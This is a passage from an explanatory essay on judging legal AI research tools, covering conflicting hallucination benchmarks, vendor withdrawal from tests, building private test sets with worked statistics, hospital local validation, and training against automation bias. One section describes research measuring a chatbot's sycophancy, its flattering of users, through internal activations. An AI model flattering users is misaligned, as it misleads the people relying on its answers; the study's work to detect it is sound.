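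Some disagreements appear only in secondary accounts. LawSites gives 210 questions and an 11-point drop on multi-jurisdiction questions, but the report itself gives 200 questions and a 14-point drop.

### Vendors that could leave

The newer test doesn't include the Ohio lawyer's tool or its main competitor. Their vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, didn't opt in and gave no reason, according to LawSites. A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then didn't want its results published.

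Vals AI lets each vendor withdraw its product before publication, and it tests products only with their makers' approval. It also discloses a customer relationship with at least one participant.

When vendors can withdraw from a test, the published scores can rise without any tool getting better. Suppose six vendors score 62%, 66%, 70%, 75%, 77% and 79% on a test where lawyers score 69%. The vendors' average is 71.5%, and two of them do worse than the lawyers. If those two withdraw, the published average rises to 75.3% and every remaining product beats the lawyers. We don't know whether anything like this happened in 2025. A vendor may also withdraw because it has more to lose than to gain. Artificial Lawyer suggests this is true of the biggest brands, since even a narrow defeat would embarrass them.

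Magesh and colleagues tested products without the vendors' cooperation, so no vendor could remove a bad result. But Thomson Reuters refused them access to AI-Assisted Research three times, so their first results, in May 2024, included only one of its products, Ask Practical Law AI. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker, who objected that they had tested the wrong product. Thomson Reuters made the same objection and then gave them access to AI-Assisted Research.

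Researchers who need vendors' permission get suitable products and proper access, but their comparisons lack the market leaders. Researchers who don't ask permission may be able to test the market leaders, but only through whatever product and interface is available. Thomson Reuters wants benchmarks and definitions developed in partnership with the industry. Magesh and colleagues reply that vendor-driven audits have missed serious problems in other fields, such as face recognition and hiring software, and call for professional organisations and other third parties to lead.

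### Where the figure of 90% comes from

Colbert expected a follow-up study of the right product to show good results. When the researchers ran it, AI-Assisted Research gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often. According to Artificial Lawyer, Thomson Reuters then published its own figure of about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", after testing the product on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one resolved disagreements.

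This is closer to a real conflict, because both figures concern the same product at about the same time. A different treatment of refusals can't account for the whole gap. If we counted every incomplete Westlaw answer in the 2024 study as accurate, its accuracy would rise from 42% to 67%. To reach 90%, we would also have to count 23 of the 33 hallucinated answers per 100 questions as accurate.

A more lenient definition of error might explain the disagreement. If Thomson Reuters counted an answer as accurate whenever its main conclusion was right, many answers that Magesh and colleagues called hallucinated would count as accurate. Easier questions could have the same effect. Without the company's questions, answers and grading rules, outsiders can't tell which explanation, if either, is right.

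Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* describes a test from February 2025 in which CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' general legal assistant, averaged 79.5% on four tasks, including 89.6% on answering questions about documents and 77.2% on summarising them. None of the four tasks was case-law research, so the result is weak evidence about how well AI-Assisted Research performs. A buyer may still see the same company's name beside 42%, 79.5% and 90%.

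The two Vals AI reports also seem to disagree about research, but they tested different products, lawyers and tasks, and the grading changed from software in February to people in October. In February, the only research task was to find information in EDGAR, the database of American company filings. The lawyers scored 70.1% and Oliver, the only AI product that took part, scored 55.2%. In October, every AI product beat the lawyers at research.

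### Whether the results were already out of date

LexisNexis had a different objection to the 2024 study. In a reply printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company said its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, and that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI on 22 April and published their first results on 23 May. If the upgrade worked as described, their figures for the tool were about a month out of date when they appeared.

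This is a fair point, and Magesh and colleagues accept that their results don't cover the new version. They also noticed Lexis+ AI's responses changing during their tests. But LexisNexis did not apply the objection consistently. On 1 June, it promoted Lexis+ AI in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), citing the same study to claim accurate responses at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. That ratio came from the same old version as the hallucination rate. The Thomson Reuters product was Ask Practical Law AI, which scored 19% against 65% for Lexis+ AI. The ratio would have been about one and a half against Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers had added to the paper on 30 May.

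LexisNexis raised the same objection in February 2025. It had let Vals AI evaluate Lexis+ AI for the first Vals report but withdrew the product before publication, telling Artificial Lawyer that a significant upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate". After the October report appeared, some vendors complained that three months between testing and publication was too long. Artificial Lawyer thought the complaint was reasonable but noted that the other participants were in the same position.

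In LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a legal blogger advises reading the 2024 study with care because it seems to describe older products. The study predates Protégé, the assistant LexisNexis introduced in January 2025, and the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August. Lexis+ AI became Lexis+ with Protégé in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé*. LawSites' *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) reports that three months later the company added a feature that flags citations it can't verify against its own sources. A hallucination rate from April 2024 therefore doesn't measure how often Lexis+ with Protégé errs.

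People still use the study to judge current products. NexLaw's *The Honest Guide to Legal AI in 2026*, a marketing page from a competitor, lists "Lexis+ AI (Protege)" and supports its assessment with the study's figures, which it gives as 17% for LexisNexis and 34% for Westlaw. Neither figure belongs to a product on sale in 2026, but a buyer would have to know when the tests were done to realise that.

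A vendor can object to almost any result on the grounds that the product has since been updated. Testing and grading take time, and a company that updates its product every few months will usually have a newer version by the time they are finished. If an update were enough to cancel a result, no result, good or bad, would ever count. Lambert, who had criticised the choice of product in the 2024 study, also told Artificial Lawyer that vendors could no longer excuse a high number of made-up results by promising improvements.

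The objection becomes much stronger when the vendor shows what the update changed. Magesh and colleagues published a random half of their questions, with the tools' answers and grades, and held back the rest for future tests. A vendor could run the public half, about 100 questions, through its new version, have independent lawyers grade the answers by the same rules, and publish everything. At ten minutes per answer, the grading would take about 17 hours. Improvement on those questions alone wouldn't prove much, since the vendor could have fixed the specific errors in the paper. The unpublished half would be a better check, although it isn't perfectly secret, because the researchers had to type those questions into the vendors' products too.

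Otherwise, a reader has to judge how much of an old result still holds. The exact error rate has probably changed, but the tools may well still make the same kind of error. LLRX mentions an April 2026 appeal court ruling about a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, in which the cases were real but some quotations were false. One brief can't show how often this happens, but it is the same kind of mistake that Magesh and colleagues found two years earlier.

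Dahn of Thomson Reuters writes that lawyers would have to check every answer even if the error rate were 1%. The company and its critics disagree about how often the tool errs, but they give the lawyer in Ohio much the same advice.

### The same pattern outside law

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can change the model's score as much as any of these differences. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation published both scores on the same day, so neither the date nor the version of the model can explain the gap.

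The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, because they can all use the standard harness. The higher score shows what Astra can do with software suited to it. A legal research product is also a model inside a harness, with its own search system, documents and instructions, so the lawyer in Ohio can't infer her tool's accuracy from the score of the model it runs on, even if the vendor tells her which model it is.

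Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. METR applied different rules to the same set of outputs from GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. If separate organisations had each published one of them, readers would probably have thought the organisations strongly disagreed about the model.

### Finding out whether two results conflict

The lawyer can work through a few questions before she decides that one of two results must be wrong.

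- **Did the tests use the same product, in the same version?** The 2024 study and the October 2025 report have no product in common, so both can be right.
- **Who chose the questions, and for what purpose?** A test designed to expose weaknesses should find more errors than a sample of ordinary work, and only the sample can estimate how often a tool errs on that work.
- **Would both tests give the same mark to the same answer?** She can take one flawed answer, such as a correct memo with one bad citation, and grade it by each set of rules.
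- **What happened to questions the tool didn't answer?** If a report gives separate figures for right answers, wrong answers and refusals, she can recalculate the rate she needs. A single percentage doesn't allow this.
- **What could the tool use?** Instructions about where to search, repeated attempts and special software can all raise a score, and her firm may not have them.
- **Who graded the answers, and against what?** A grader who works from a detailed model answer will mark down a short reply that a partner might have preferred.
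- **Could a vendor withdraw after seeing its score?** If so, the published products may be better than the market as a whole.
- **Is the gap bigger than chance would produce?** The four AI products in the October report were within 4 points of each other on about 200 questions, which is too close to rank them with any confidence.

The two figures for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, 42% and 90%, are only partly comparable. They concern the same product at about the same time, and the gap is far too large to be chance. But Thomson Reuters hasn't published its questions or grading rules, so readers can't tell whether the company and the researchers would grade even one answer differently. To find out, the same graders would have to mark a sample of answers from both tests, once by each set of rules.

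## Testing a tool on one's own work

A published error rate is measured on other people's questions, and often on an older version of the tool. In daily use, the lawyer in Ohio learns mostly about the errors she happens to notice. She could test the current version on questions from her own practice. People who recommend this disagree about how formal the test needs to be.

### Learning by use or by testing

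Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI at work, is a prominent advocate of learning AI tools by using them. In The Art of Manliness' *Podcast #1,065*, he explains why everyone should spend at least 10 hours experimenting with chatbots. The programmer Simon Willison quotes his advice to pick a language model and "just use it to do serious stuff". Mollick also suggests keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do, and retrying them after each update.

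One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* describes one of Ethan Mollick's more playful tests. He asks every image and video model for an otter on a plane, much as Simon Willison asks every model to draw a pelican on a bike. He writes that with practice, people start to see differences between models that are hard to describe but easy to recognise. A researcher at Epoch AI thinks subjective judgements on realistic tasks are underrated, and tried the best available AI agents on three tasks from his workplace.

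Others want structured tests with known answers. The best-known argument comes from medicine. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) call on hospitals to test each model on their own patients before using it and to keep repeating the test.

Mollick says impressions can be enough for individuals, but that organisations should test AI systematically on their actual work, run each task several times and have experts assess the results. To show why, he asked several models ten times each to rate a dubious business idea, delivering guacamole by drone. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely from those of other models, so a company that used only one model would get the same slant in all its advice. In another post that Willison quotes, Mollick asks whether firms have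 staff ready to run each new model through internal tests.

The lawyer is an individual, but her clients bear the consequences of her mistakes. She can rely on her impressions of the tool only to the extent that they match its accuracy. The impossibility list contains only tasks the tool fails, so it can show that an update has improved the tool but not that the tool now fails tasks it used to do correctly.

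### What informal tests pick up

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied what many users call "vibe-testing". They surveyed 51 people, nearly all with a technical background, and found that 82% had done it, most often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing two models' answers side by side. Most of them (86%) had also come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

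Part of the reason may be that benchmark questions aren't worded the way users would word them. Itzhak and colleagues had an AI rewrite programming problems to suit four imaginary users, and AI graders then chose which of two models' answers would suit each user better. For the imaginary beginner, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, in 3% of comparisons with the original wording and 77% with the personalised wording. With neutral rewording, the figure was 6%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because human and AI graders agreed less on the personalised questions. Still, the lawyer has good reason to test her tool with questions in her own words.

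Professionals who build AI products also start informally. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 of them, and 12 began with "vibe checks". One used the checks to decide what to look for, then generated a larger batch of answers for users to rate. Another, who was building a creative writing assistant, marked each answer out of ten in a huge spreadsheet but said the process was still based on vibes. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models, not a failure of method. This is convincing for finding errors, since nobody can write a test for a kind of error they have never imagined. But people's impressions seem to be a poor way to estimate how often the errors happen.

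Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each do three tasks with one of six models. Beforehand, a web page described the model either accurately or as a better or worse one from the same company. Before using the model, people who expected a better one rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.8. The gap narrowed during the session but didn't close. The quality of people's work depended on the real model, not the description. Changes in their opinions were closely linked to whether the model had met their expectations, but had no clear link to how well they had done.

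This experiment may understate how much people notice. An AI graded the work, and its scores correlated only weakly (about 0.3) with human graders' scores, so the experiment could have missed a modest link between performance and opinion. One of the tasks, inventing funny acronyms, also had no right answer.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) showed 126 people pairs of AI-written plans for solving maths and trivia questions, which have right answers, and asked which plan would help more. The participants then worked through one of the two plans, chosen at random. Their preferences predicted the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants tended to prefer short plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature made a plan more useful. The researchers had checked the quality of all the plans,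 so people might do better at telling a good tool from a bad one.

People can learn much more from an informal test of a tool when they know the subject. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of users' conversations with AI, in which 9 of the 12 responses with factual claims contained an error. Twice, the user had chosen the response with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the model and eventually caught it making something up. The lawyer could do the same in her own field and learn that the tool can fail, but she wouldn't learn how often it does.

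### Building a private test set

She can measure the tool's error rate on a small collection of past cases with known answers and still learn what informal trials teach. She can start by drawing 50 research questions at random from last year's files, using only those whose answers someone has confirmed from the sources. Drawing at random helps because the questions she remembers best are probably unusual. A programmer could use old bugs that have reliable tests, and a doctor could use questions that a pharmacist has settled. Anyone who does this has to remove confidential details or use a tool approved for confidential information.

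The lawyer then adds about ten difficult questions. Six might be questions the tool has previously gotten wrong, such as one where it relied on an overruled case. The other four might each contain a false premise. She should report these results separately so that they don't distort the error rate for ordinary work.

Questions she saved because the tool got them wrong can also lead her to mistake luck for progress. If the tool gets a question wrong half the time, it has an even chance of getting it right on the next try without having improved. Before an update arrives, she should therefore run the current version on the whole set again and save those answers as the baseline, because the vendor may not keep the old version available.

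Before reading the answers, she writes down what counts as wrong. Otherwise she may adjust her standard to fit answers she likes. People are not good at saying what drives their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted AI help, but it had almost no effect on their choices. For her standard, she could use Magesh and colleagues' definition of a hallucination and count refusals separately. A written rule can be impractical, so she should first try it on a few answers from outside the test set. If she changes it later, she has to grade everything again.

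After the update, a colleague mixes the old and new answers in random order and removes anything that identifies the version. The lawyer grades them all, including any old answers she has already graded. If she graded only the new ones, she would know which version she was looking at, and the announcement could influence her as it influenced the users in the study by Morabito and colleagues. Hiding the version works less well if the two versions have recognisably different styles.

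AI graders need the same precaution. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that falsely labeling which model wrote a text shifted AI graders' preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that experiments with real model names can't separate a grader's preference for its own work from the effect of the models' reputations. The cause doesn't matter much to the lawyer, because she can hide the names either way.

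She also needs to ask each question more than once. Suppose the tool gets a question right 90% of the time and the update changes nothing. If she asks once before the update and once after, there is an 18% chance that one answer will be right and the other wrong. If she asks three times before and three times after, and goes by the majority each time, the chance falls to about 5%. Three answers to one question still count as one case, because they don't show how the tool handles other questions.

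She repeats the comparison after every update she hears about, and occasionally when she hasn't heard of one, since vendors don't announce every change.

The same test can measure her own item-level judgement as well as the tool's errors. If, before looking at the key, she notes whether she would have accepted each answer, she can calculate her d′ and see which kinds of wrong answer she wrongly accepts.

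### Why medicine wants repeated local tests

Hospitals faced this problem before generative AI, with programs such as those that predict which patients will develop sepsis. Researchers usually test such a program on patients from outside the place where they developed it, which they call external validation. Youssef and colleagues argue that passing this test on one or a few sets of patients doesn't show that a program will work in a particular hospital. For example, how well a program predicts which patients will return to hospital depends partly on how care is organised, so they write that it would need explaining if one worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

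Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a program's performance is likely to vary because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time. Youssef and colleagues add that staff respond differently to the same prediction, so a program with stable accuracy can still be useful in one hospital but not in another.

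Under their proposal, the hospital first tests the program on its past records. It then runs the program in "silent mode" on current patients, recording the predictions without showing them to staff and later comparing them with what happened. After that, it repeats the evaluation regularly. The lawyer could copy the silent mode by having the tool answer questions that a colleague is already researching, and comparing the answers only once the colleague has finished. This would take little extra research time and keep the tool from influencing the colleague's answer.

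Not everyone agrees that local tests should replace external ones. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, but agrees that no tool is ever fully validated and that the tests need repeating. The disagreement matters less to a hospital than to a developer, because a hospital can use outside studies to decide which tools to try and its own test to decide whether to rely on one.

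Radiologists have since worked out what this could look like in practice. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, compare it to the way hospitals keep their own records of which antibiotics work against local bacteria. They propose a similar record for each AI tool, broken down by scanner, type of examination and group of patients. For departments without data specialists, they suggest a minimum standard:

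- Before using the tool, define what it is for, collect a representative set of local cases, and compare its output with radiologists' readings or another accepted standard.
- Afterwards, track how many alerts it raises, how often radiologists overrule it, and any unexpected failures.
- Check again after changes to software, scanners or procedures.

They also want each hospital to decide in advance who can pause or withdraw a tool. A law firm would benefit from this too, because a bad test result is of little use if nobody has authority to act on it.

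The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI also recommended local validation and monitoring of AI tools in September 2025, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. The coalition describes the recommendations as high-level. *Large language models in healthcare* (2026) extends this advice to generative AI and advises hospitals to reassess their tools after each model update.

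The argument for testing a tool on one's own work is stronger than the evidence that doing so works. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found only a few good studies of hospitals monitoring AI in live use, mostly in rich countries and in technically advanced fields such as radiology. Youssef and colleagues expect hospitals to adjust a program to their own data when it performs badly. Someone who buys a finished legal tool usually can't adjust it, but can use it for different tasks or check its answers more thoroughly.

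### What 50 or 100 cases can show

Even if the tool gets all 50 ordinary questions right, it may still make errors on others. If its true error rate were 6%, the chance of 50 right answers would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. A 6% rate is therefore barely ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level, and a 5% rate is not ruled out. In general, after n cases without an error, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3/n.

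The table gives more exact limits, including for tests with one or two errors.

| Ordinary cases tested | Highest plausible error rate with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

A perfect score on a small test can therefore justify lighter checking only for low-stakes work. In the earlier example, a check cost $50 and caught 80% of errors. If the true error rate could be as high as 5.8%, skipping that check is safe only when a wrong answer would cost less than about $1,100. If a wrong answer would cost $10,000, she would need about 480 cases without an error before she could stop checking. She should keep checking answers that could make a client lose a lawsuit, however well the tool scores.

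A small test can reveal more about an update, because she can compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the results for the 50 ordinary questions are as follows.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 35 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 1 | 6 |

The new version has broken 8 cases and fixed 1. The other 41 cases don't help to decide which version is better, because both versions did equally well on them. If the update had made the tool neither better nor worse overall, each of the 9 changed cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is

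2 × (9 + 1) / 2^9 = 20/512, or about 0.04.

The tool's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% on the same 50 questions. So uneven a split between answers that got worse and answers that improved would be unusual by luck alone, so the tool has probably become worse at this kind of work. Reusing the questions makes the comparison more precise. If the percentages had come from two separate sets of 50 questions, a standard test would give a probability of about 0.09 that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, which is weaker evidence.

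The paired test needs at least six changed cases to reach the usual 5% level. Even if five cases break and none improve, the probability of a split that uneven by chance is 0.06. With four broken and five fixed, as in the earlier example of regressions, the test shows no sign of an overall change. But it compares only the totals, so she should still read the four broken cases, because one may be a kind of question she had stopped checking.

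### How much to trust checks from before the update

The lawyer may also have a record of random checks on her everyday work. Suppose she found 10 errors in 200 checks before an update and has found 4 in 20 since. She could pool all the results, ignore the old ones, or do something in between. If w is the weight she gives each old check compared with a new one, her estimate of the current error rate is

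(10w + 4) / (200w + 20).

| Weight on old checks | Calculation | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full (w = 1) | 14 / 220 | 6.4% |
| One-tenth (w = 0.1) | 5 / 40 | 12.5% |
| None (w = 0) | 4 / 20 | 20% |

The weight she gives her old checks depends on how much she thinks the tool has changed. She would count them fully if only the version number had changed. If she treats the new version as a product she has never seen, she gives them no weight and has only 20 checks, which are compatible with any error rate from about 6% to 44%. With a weight of one-tenth, she learns as much about the new version from ten old checks as from one new one.

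She can look for evidence about how much weight to give her old checks. If the error rate were still 5%, she would find 4 or more errors in 20 checks less than 2% of the time, so giving the old checks full weight is hard to defend here. A change to the page layout would justify more weight than a new model. She can also use different weights for different work. If the vendor has replaced only the collection of state court decisions, her old checks on federal law may still be nearly as informative as new ones.

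She often doesn't need an exact weight to decide. If a wrong answer would cost $600, the $50 check is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 10%. Her estimate is above that level for any weight below about 0.18, so she only has to decide whether an old check is worth more or less than about a fifth of a new one. The weight also matters less as she collects new results. If she does 80 more checks and the tool still errs 20% of the time, the three estimates become 10%, 17.5% and 20%.

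### What a private test misses

A small test will usually miss rare, serious errors. If one answer in 500 contains a mistake that could ruin a case, a random set of 50 has a 90% chance of containing none. A professional would need to check about 1,500 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. Adding questions chosen to provoke serious errors can show whether the tool fails in ways she already fears, but not how often those failures occur in ordinary work, and it can't cover dangers she hasn't thought of.

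Her own mistakes can also end up in the answer key. If she wrongly believes that a rule still applies, running the test more often won't reveal her mistake. A colleague with a different background might notice it. Awais and Rehman suggest saving time by sampling cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagree, but this can't find a tumour that both missed. They also recommend looking at safety incidents and cases that went badly, which would reveal some of those errors, though only after a patient had been harmed.

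Saved cases gradually stop resembling current work. The law changes, clients bring new problems, and a lawyer who comes to trust her tool will probably give it harder questions. She could replace ten of the 50 ordinary cases at each update and keep the other 40 for the paired comparison. But she would have fewer cases for detecting a change, and she would have to confirm the answers to the new ones.

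A test may also show that something is wrong without showing what to do about it. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the "results-actionability gap". The product teams they interviewed often couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the search or the model. This is less of a problem for the lawyer, who doesn't have to repair the tool, only decide whether to keep using it for that kind of question and how carefully to check its answers.

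Time is the biggest obstacle for a small firm. If each of the 60 cases takes 10 minutes to prepare, the set takes 10 hours. Grading one old and one new answer per case, at three minutes each, takes another 6 hours. To save time, she can grade the repeat answers only for cases where the first two results differ. Twelve such cases would add about two and a half hours, bringing the grading to eight and a half hours per update. If the vendor updates the tool six times a year, that comes to about 50 hours. Ten lawyers could share that easily, but it is more than a full working week for a lawyer on her own. Of the 11 practitioners in the study by van der Maden and colleagues who had tried to turn informal checks into a reusable system, most hadn't yet done so as well as they wanted, even though they build AI products for a living.

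A lawyer testing a tool on her own could limit the test to work where the result might change what she does. She will check every answer that goes into a court filing anyway, so measuring the error rate there would rarely save her any checking. For routine internal summaries, where a mistake costs a few hundred dollars, testing 50 may be enough for her to learn whether she can read some of them less closely.

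## Training, professional duties and notice of changes

The lawyer in Ohio could spend more than a week every year testing her tool and still learn of an update only after it had misled her. Her firm can do things she can't do alone, such as train its staff on known errors or refuse to buy from vendors that don't announce changes. Professional bodies and regulators can set rules, and vendors can keep old versions running. Researchers have tested several kinds of training in experiments, but there is much less evidence on whether rules and notices work.

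### Practising on planted errors

A trainer can warn people that a machine sometimes fails, or let them see it fail when nothing is at stake. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared the two by having 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students had learned to find faults themselves and were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults that occurred during training.

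In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had therefore learned about as much from one failure during the test as the second had learned from training, but the training had the advantage that its failures did no damage.

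The training made little difference when the aid raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis, as it did for the last fault. In that case, 74% of the students made the wrong repair. Of these students, a fifth had looked at all the information that proved the diagnosis wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Students who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm.

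If the same is true of legal work, trainees who practise on memos with invented cases will learn to check that cases exist, but may get no better at noticing when the tool has misdescribed a real one. The examples would then need to change whenever the tool's typical errors do. A firm that runs its own test set can get new examples from the wrong answers it finds when grading after each update. If ten lawyers each spent half an hour on these, the training would take five hours of staff time.

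The firm could also plant errors in everyday work, so that errors don't become so rare that reviewers stop looking for them. If a tool errs 1% of the time and the firm adds four flawed memos to every 96 real ones, about 5% of what reviewers read will be wrong. Airport scanners similarly insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage. The firm would have to tell reviewers about each planted memo as soon as they had judged it, and make sure none reached a client.

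*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes, however, that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft experiment is consistent with this. Training made the error less common, but nearly one in five of the better-trained students still missed the fault.

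### Deciding before seeing the answer

An employer can also change the order of work, so that people form their own view before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first and could then revise their choice, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

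People who decide first can still be swayed by bad advice. The dermatology physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues decided first, but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. Deciding first also suits a diagnosis better than a memo, because a doctor usually has a first impression of a patient, while a lawyer may have none of an unfamiliar question. The lawyer could instead spend two minutes writing down which statute she expects to matter and what would change the answer, which would take less than seven hours a year for 200 memos.

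### Courses in AI literacy

Many employers offer a general course on what AI can and can't do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives detailed results for the trial of 44 physicians that NEJM Clinician summarised. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received faulty advice on three of the six cases still scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors did not affect their scores on the other three cases, they scored about 28 points lower on the three with faulty advice.

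Physicians in the trial were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. The trial did not measure how much the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. A course of that length would take ten lawyers 200 hours in total, about four times the hours needed to grade the private test set for a year.

Other studies have compared people who took a course with people who didn't, but on easier outcomes. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. Afterwards they scored 55.2 on an AI literacy questionnaire, against 51.4 for people who had not done the exercise. They rated higher on data and on the concepts behind AI, but not significantly higher on recognising when AI was trying to persuade them. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school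 pupils used a language model for a science task, at least in the short term. According to the paper, such a short course is unlikely to produce stable expertise, and future studies should measure what people do as well as what they say about themselves.

Explaining how a tool works may lead people to leave more errors in their work. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes. Half watched a video of about four minutes on how to use the assistant, and the others watched one of about nine minutes that also explained how it generated its suggestions. The second group understood the assistant better but left more errors in their letters, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. They also seem to have accepted more of the faulty suggestions.

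Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. They had predicted the opposite result, and in a pilot with eight people, those who saw the longer video had accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions (11% against 22%). The letters were about equally good in other respects. A larger study is needed to confirm the result, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who can explain how a language model works will be better at catching its mistakes.

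None of these experiments replaced the tool after the training and tested people again. Bansal and colleagues did replace the program halfway through their experiment, but they did so to compare updates, not ways of preparing people for them. Employers therefore don't know whether training on one version of a tool still helps with the next.

### Warnings at the moment of use

A warning beside each answer requires users to remember and practise less than a course does. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one on 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of them with planted errors. According to the trial's recruitment page on Decentrialz, which has the same title, all participants needed at least ten hours of earlier training. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light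 for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

The physicians saw a benchmark figure for the tool as a whole and a traffic light for each item. Because everyone in the group saw both, the trial can't show which one helped. The benchmark figure would go out of date with the next version of ChatGPT. The traffic light would still work, but it was based on the average rating from three other language models, which their vendors also update. The light may also do better on planted errors than on natural ones. When all the models share a mistake, as the eight models in *Facts Fade Fast* did with outdated medical advice, it could be green for a wrong answer.

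Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tried showing people what was happening inside the model. They first had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer the same questions while behaving honestly and while behaving sycophantically, meaning that it flattered the user. The difference between its average internal numbers in the two conditions gives a direction, v. If a is the list of internal numbers just before the model begins a reply, then

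s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

measures how far the model has moved in the sycophantic direction. The researchers calculated such scores for six traits, including empathy and toxicity, and displayed them beside the chat.

The 246 participants rated the same traits. Without the display, ten minutes of conversation made their ratings less accurate. On a scale from −1 to 1, their typical error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it with one chatbot, and from 0.63 to 0.71 with another. In a second session, people with a display were about a third of a standard deviation closer to the scores than people without one. A display that changed during the conversation worked better than a fixed one. People who never had a display became more confident in their predictions even though their predictions had not improved.

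However, the researchers judged people against the same scores they had been shown, so part of the improvement may only show that people read the display. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, although its internal score was below zero throughout. The replies did read as supportive, so the participant wasn't obviously wrong. The study also didn't measure whether people spotted false answers. A version for professionals would need a signal for likely errors. The vendor would have to supply it, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of most commercial models and the directions would need recalculating for every new model.

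### What lawyers and employers have to do

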